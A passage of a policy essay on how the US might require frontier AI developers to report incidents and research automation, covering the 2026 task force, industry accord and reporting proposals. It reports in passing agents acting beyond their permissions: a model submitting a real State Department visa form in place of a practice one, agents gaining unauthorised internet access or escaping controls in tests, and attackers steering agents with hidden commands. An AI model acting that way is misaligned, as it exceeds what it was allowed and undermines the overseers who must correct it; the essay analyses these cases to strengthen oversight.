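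They might not recognise that chance if they had it. Barnett concedes that no clear signal marks the point of no return, and that tests often miss important capabilities. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called AI leaders' warnings about threats to human existence alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

But doubt about the danger is also a reason to collect evidence. Researchers disagree about whether automating AI research with AI will lead to runaway progress or stall. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, points out in its plan *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that companies hold the evidence and have an incentive to keep it private. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of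 AI research, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* With regular figures from every large developer, officials could better judge whether those employees or Bessent had the stronger case.

### The case for relying on cooperation

The Trump administration wants information from developers but prefers to get it without a new law. When the White House announced the September accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump says more regulation would make it harder for the United States to compete with China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, takes the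 milder view that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require companies to collaborate with government.

An incident involving visa applications at Anthropic is good evidence for this view. The company's model was supposed to fill in a practice visa form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one on the State Department's website. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). California's definition of a critical safety incident probably would not have covered it.

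CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that many of the year's other disclosures came weeks or months late. Some of this delay came from ignorance, which a duty to report does not fix.

Competition gives companies a further reason not to report incidents. A developer that admits to three incidents looks worse than a rival that admits to none, even if the rival had ten. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to hesitate unless they know competitors will report too. They suggest that companies pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. This would discourage companies from leaving, but a company with a lot to hide could decline to join.

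The administration also backs its requests with threats. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has vowed to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Like the agency threats that Wu defends, such threats work only when officials notice that a company is withholding something.

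Companies may prefer a statute to this kind of pressure. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy in August, while it was working out unpublished safety measures with AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that officials regularly block model releases on unspecified criteria. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published proposals for federal legislation, so not all developers oppose binding rules.

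### Whether a duty would deliver the facts

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosure of safety tests could deter developers from testing rigorously, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore proposes requiring testing as well. Developers would have to evaluate their models for five kinds of risk, including hacking ability and loss of control, and government examiners would check that they had. But the required tests can't include ones nobody has thought of, so a company lawyer could still advise a researcher not to try an unusual test whose result might be awkward to report.

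Companies may also comply by filing reports that contain very little information. The advocacy group would therefore require figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used by AI agents doing research autonomously. Developers' own estimates of how much human work the agents replace would only supplement these figures. A company might report, for example, that agents used 40% of the computing power for experiments last quarter, up from 25%, and that staff examined one in twenty of their results. Such figures leave less room for vagueness than a statement that AI has "considerably" sped up research.

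Even exact figures can mislead. Suppose one engineer approves 3,000 changes that AI agents make to a company's code in an eight-hour day. The company can truthfully report that a human reviewed every change, even though she averaged less than ten seconds on each. The group would therefore also have developers report whether people can properly assess the agents' work, given its volume and speed.

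Officials must then be able to understand the reports they receive. CAISSI, the federal testing centre, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Kolt and colleagues answer that a reporting law could come with money to build expertise. But Congress would have to provide that money, and hiring experts takes time. If the reporting duty starts before they are hired, the early reports may go to people who cannot interpret them.

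Too many reports could be as harmful as too few. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues warn in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) that vague definitions may cause both problems. Companies that fear being punished for not reporting will report trivial matters, while those unsure whether the law protects a particular report will withhold it.

Definitions also go out of date. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years at the slower rate, or in less than seven months at the faster one. Legislators can't revise a threshold that often, so Americans for Responsible Innovation would put broad categories in the statute and let a regulator set the details and review the threshold on a fixed schedule.

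This flexibility also creates a risk that the regulator will never write the rules. The Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. A statute could reduce this risk by setting a deadline and specifying a simple report that companies must file until the detailed rules are ready.

### What compulsory reporting would cost

The most common complaint is about delay. When the Biden administration announced in January 2024 that developers were starting to report to the Commerce Department, industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). David Sacks made a similar point about the June 2026 order on voluntary testing, welcoming a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 because companies could then comply without delaying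 releases (Insurance Journal, 2026).

A duty to report need not delay a developer's work. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes quarterly filings, which would let a developer keep working while officials read about what it had done. The group's full plan also includes government examinations and emergency orders to halt dangerous work, which would last 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. Critics might object that the plan would cause delay, but that applies mainly to the halt orders, and Congress could adopt the filings without them.

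Keeping the reports secret is a more serious concern, because one office that held every developer's reports would be an attractive target for spies. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting who sees what, even within government, so that evidence about biological weapons, for example, goes only to the agencies that deal with them. Governments could also leave the most dangerous material out of routine reports, since officials do not need a model's weights or training methods to learn that AI agents run most of a company's experiments.

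The Internet Governance Project (2026) objects to state-run clearinghouses for software flaws because they encourage groupthink, give companies a chance to capture their regulators and let the state see more of private companies' technology. It prefers decentralised disclosure, on the model of Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

This argument is strong for software flaws, because the people who maintain the software most need the warning. It is weaker for the automation of AI research, because no outside company can remove that risk, and a government is probably the only body that could respond to it across the industry.

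Legal duties may also make companies less candid. An engineer who would speculate freely in a meeting may say much less once lawyers have to approve each sentence. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes penalties for knowingly false statements and failure to keep the required records, but none for a truthful disclosure alone. It would also protect companies that correct honest mistakes in their filings. Kolt and colleagues go further and suggest protecting companies from legal liability that arises from their reports.

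Whether that protection is wise depends on what it covers. If Tarn Ammonia reports its jammed valve, a law could bar townspeople from using the report as evidence in court but still let them sue over the valve. If the law also protected Tarn from any claim about the valve, the company could escape responsibility for the danger by disclosing it.

American companies might argue that a reporting law violates the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California rule that required online businesses to assess in writing how their services might expose children to harm. The court objected that the rule forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject, even though only the state would have received the assessments. Courts might treat AI incident reports differently because they concern what software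 did, not what children may read. But a law that requires dates, events and measurements would probably be easier to defend than one that requires a company's opinions about catastrophic risk.

The burden on small firms is the easiest of these problems to reduce. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes covering only developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million or more on training in the past year. If the filings took ten employees who cost $300,000 each, the $3 million total would be 3% of the training budget of a company that spends $100 million, and 0.03% for one that spends $10 billion. However, the exemption would miss the same efficient developers that the state laws miss.

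Nobody can calculate whether the benefits exceed the costs, since the main benefit would be a better chance of preventing events that may never happen. Barnett's full programme, which includes tracking AI chips around the world, would be expensive. Confidential reports from a handful of rich companies would cost far less, so they could be worthwhile even if officials think a catastrophe is quite unlikely.

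### What different proposals would reveal

A bill described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure requirements for the largest AI models. The commission's rules would determine how much officials learned. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose building instead on the rules that require companies to inform investors. Investors put effective pressure on mine owners after the Dodd-Frank Act. But investor disclosure rules would not cover developers that stay private, and a public filing is a poor place for dangerous details.

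Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a confidential version of the reporting that American public companies provide to investors. Those companies file quarterly accounts and announce major events within four business days. Frontier developers would tell the government on the same schedule how far they had automated their research, including work with unreleased models. The government would publish periodic reports that combine the companies' figures. Developers would also have to report safety incidents promptly, and an incident or a tip from an employee could prompt an inspection.

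The filings would cover all of a developer's research. Unlike California's quarterly summaries, they could therefore reveal rapid automation even if the company did much of the work with models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 has the most useful definition of an incident. It defines a "control incident" by what an agent did without instructions, so officials do not have to establish that the agent was deceptive or that the risk of catastrophe rose, as they do in California. But the definition excludes some serious events. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that if an attacker tricks an agent with a hidden command, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. A law based on this definition would need a separate category for such attacks.

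### Coordinated disclosure

O'Brien and colleagues propose a mixture of compulsory and voluntary reporting for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. They base it loosely on how security researchers handle software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw privately tells the people who can fix it and gives them time to do so before publishing.

In the AI version, "finders" send evidence to a coordinator inside the government. Developers might be legally required to report, while independent researchers could report voluntarily. The coordinator passes important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. For example, if a developer found before release that its model could break into power stations' control systems, the coordinator could alert the energy department and grid operators. They could then use the model to find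 and repair weak points before outsiders knew about the capability.

This arrangement would fill a gap in the state laws, which have no procedure for warning other developers. After the Hugging Face breach, a coordinator could have sent every developer a confidential warning. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own, which rewards participation. But a developer that refuses may be the one that most needs the warning, so urgent alerts should probably go to everyone.

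The US government already runs something similar for ordinary software. Its "Gold Eagle" clearinghouse, created under the June 2026 executive order, collects vulnerabilities that advanced AI models have found, as *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains. This would be harder to do for AI capabilities. A software flaw usually has an owner who can fix it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deceptive or autonomous models.

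The table tests several proposals against three facts from 2026 that officials could have used.

| Proposal | Agents' unauthorised internet access, which an OpenAI team saw in May | The speed-up in Anthropic's research | RubyGems activity that OpenAI had not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal guidance | Yes, if OpenAI chose to report it | No | No |
| Federal Trade Commission bill | Only if the commission's rules covered it | Only if the commission's rules covered it | No |
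| Quarterly and four-day filings, with prompt incident reports | Probably, as a safety incident | Yes, at least in part | Only if an inspection found it |
| Coordinated disclosure | Only if the team recognised a dangerous capability | Probably not | Yes, if the outsiders who found it told the coordinator |

The filings and coordinated disclosure complement each other. Developers know most about their own research, while outsiders sometimes find incidents that developers have missed.

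### The federal task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, to recommend within 120 days how the government should oversee AI. Its advice is due on 1 February 2027 if the period runs from that date. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, links the period to the start of the group's work in mid-October, which would put the deadline nearly two weeks later.

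The task force soon declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer. It did not specify what would happen to companies that failed to do so. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it agreed to develop ways for companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches and other problems. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Michael, the vice chair, took charge of designing the notification process.

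The task force's leaders have given mixed signals about mandatory rules. Clayton said on 17 October that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reported that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. He also wanted "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that didn't hold developers back. But his office had earlier described the aim as voluntary standards rather than mandatory restrictions, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reported that Michael warned in November that without a framework the public could trust, "535 legislators" might write a law that "could kill the industry".

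On 12 November Michael told the task force that he had made progress on national standards for reporting incidents. The group advised agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents, but accounts differ on whom this would help. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which carries a Bloomberg report, presents the advice as a 12-month incentive for AI companies to report. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies when AI-driven attacks overwhelm their defences. CNA's account of the meeting fits Geller's better, since it mentions protecting critical infrastructure operators that come forward.

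Relief for a bank that reports an attack would help officials learn about harm after an AI agent has left its developer, but it would do little to make the developer report that its agents had escaped their controls in a test.

Task force members met the accord's signatories again on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones still do not include a report to the government, though Michael's process could add one.

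### Choices that help, and problems that remain

Legislators could require every large developer both to file the same few measurements on fixed dates and to report certain incidents within days. Fixed dates let officials see when a filing is late. When a company reports no incidents, however, officials can't tell whether it had none or failed to report them. The law should define reportable incidents as observable events, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to the internet, so that nobody has to decide whether the agent was deceptive before reporting it.

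The law could keep the filings confidential but require the receiving office to warn other developers and senior officials of urgent dangers. Charging the largest developers for the office's costs would help it pay for experts. Inspectors should also check a random sample of filings, since penalties do little to deter false reports if nobody checks them.

Strong confidentiality protects trade secrets but prevents outside researchers from spotting errors. A low threshold for reporting incidents brings earlier warnings but also more trivial reports. Legislators could start with a low threshold and raise it once officials know which reports they never use, which is easier than discovering after an accident that the threshold was too high.

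A reporting law cannot make a company disclose a danger it has not discovered. Inspections and independent researchers would find some of what developers miss, but probably not all of it. An American law would also reveal little about a laboratory that works only in China. Barnett hopes the American and Chinese governments will exchange information about their data centres and their most advanced models, but each would need a way to check what the other sent.

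A law also cannot guarantee that officials will respond sensibly. They may understand an alarming report but let the work continue because they fear falling behind China, or they may play it down because a political superior wants good news. Congress could require officials to record their reasons and send the most serious reports to a bipartisan committee. The committee could question the decision while there was still time to change it.
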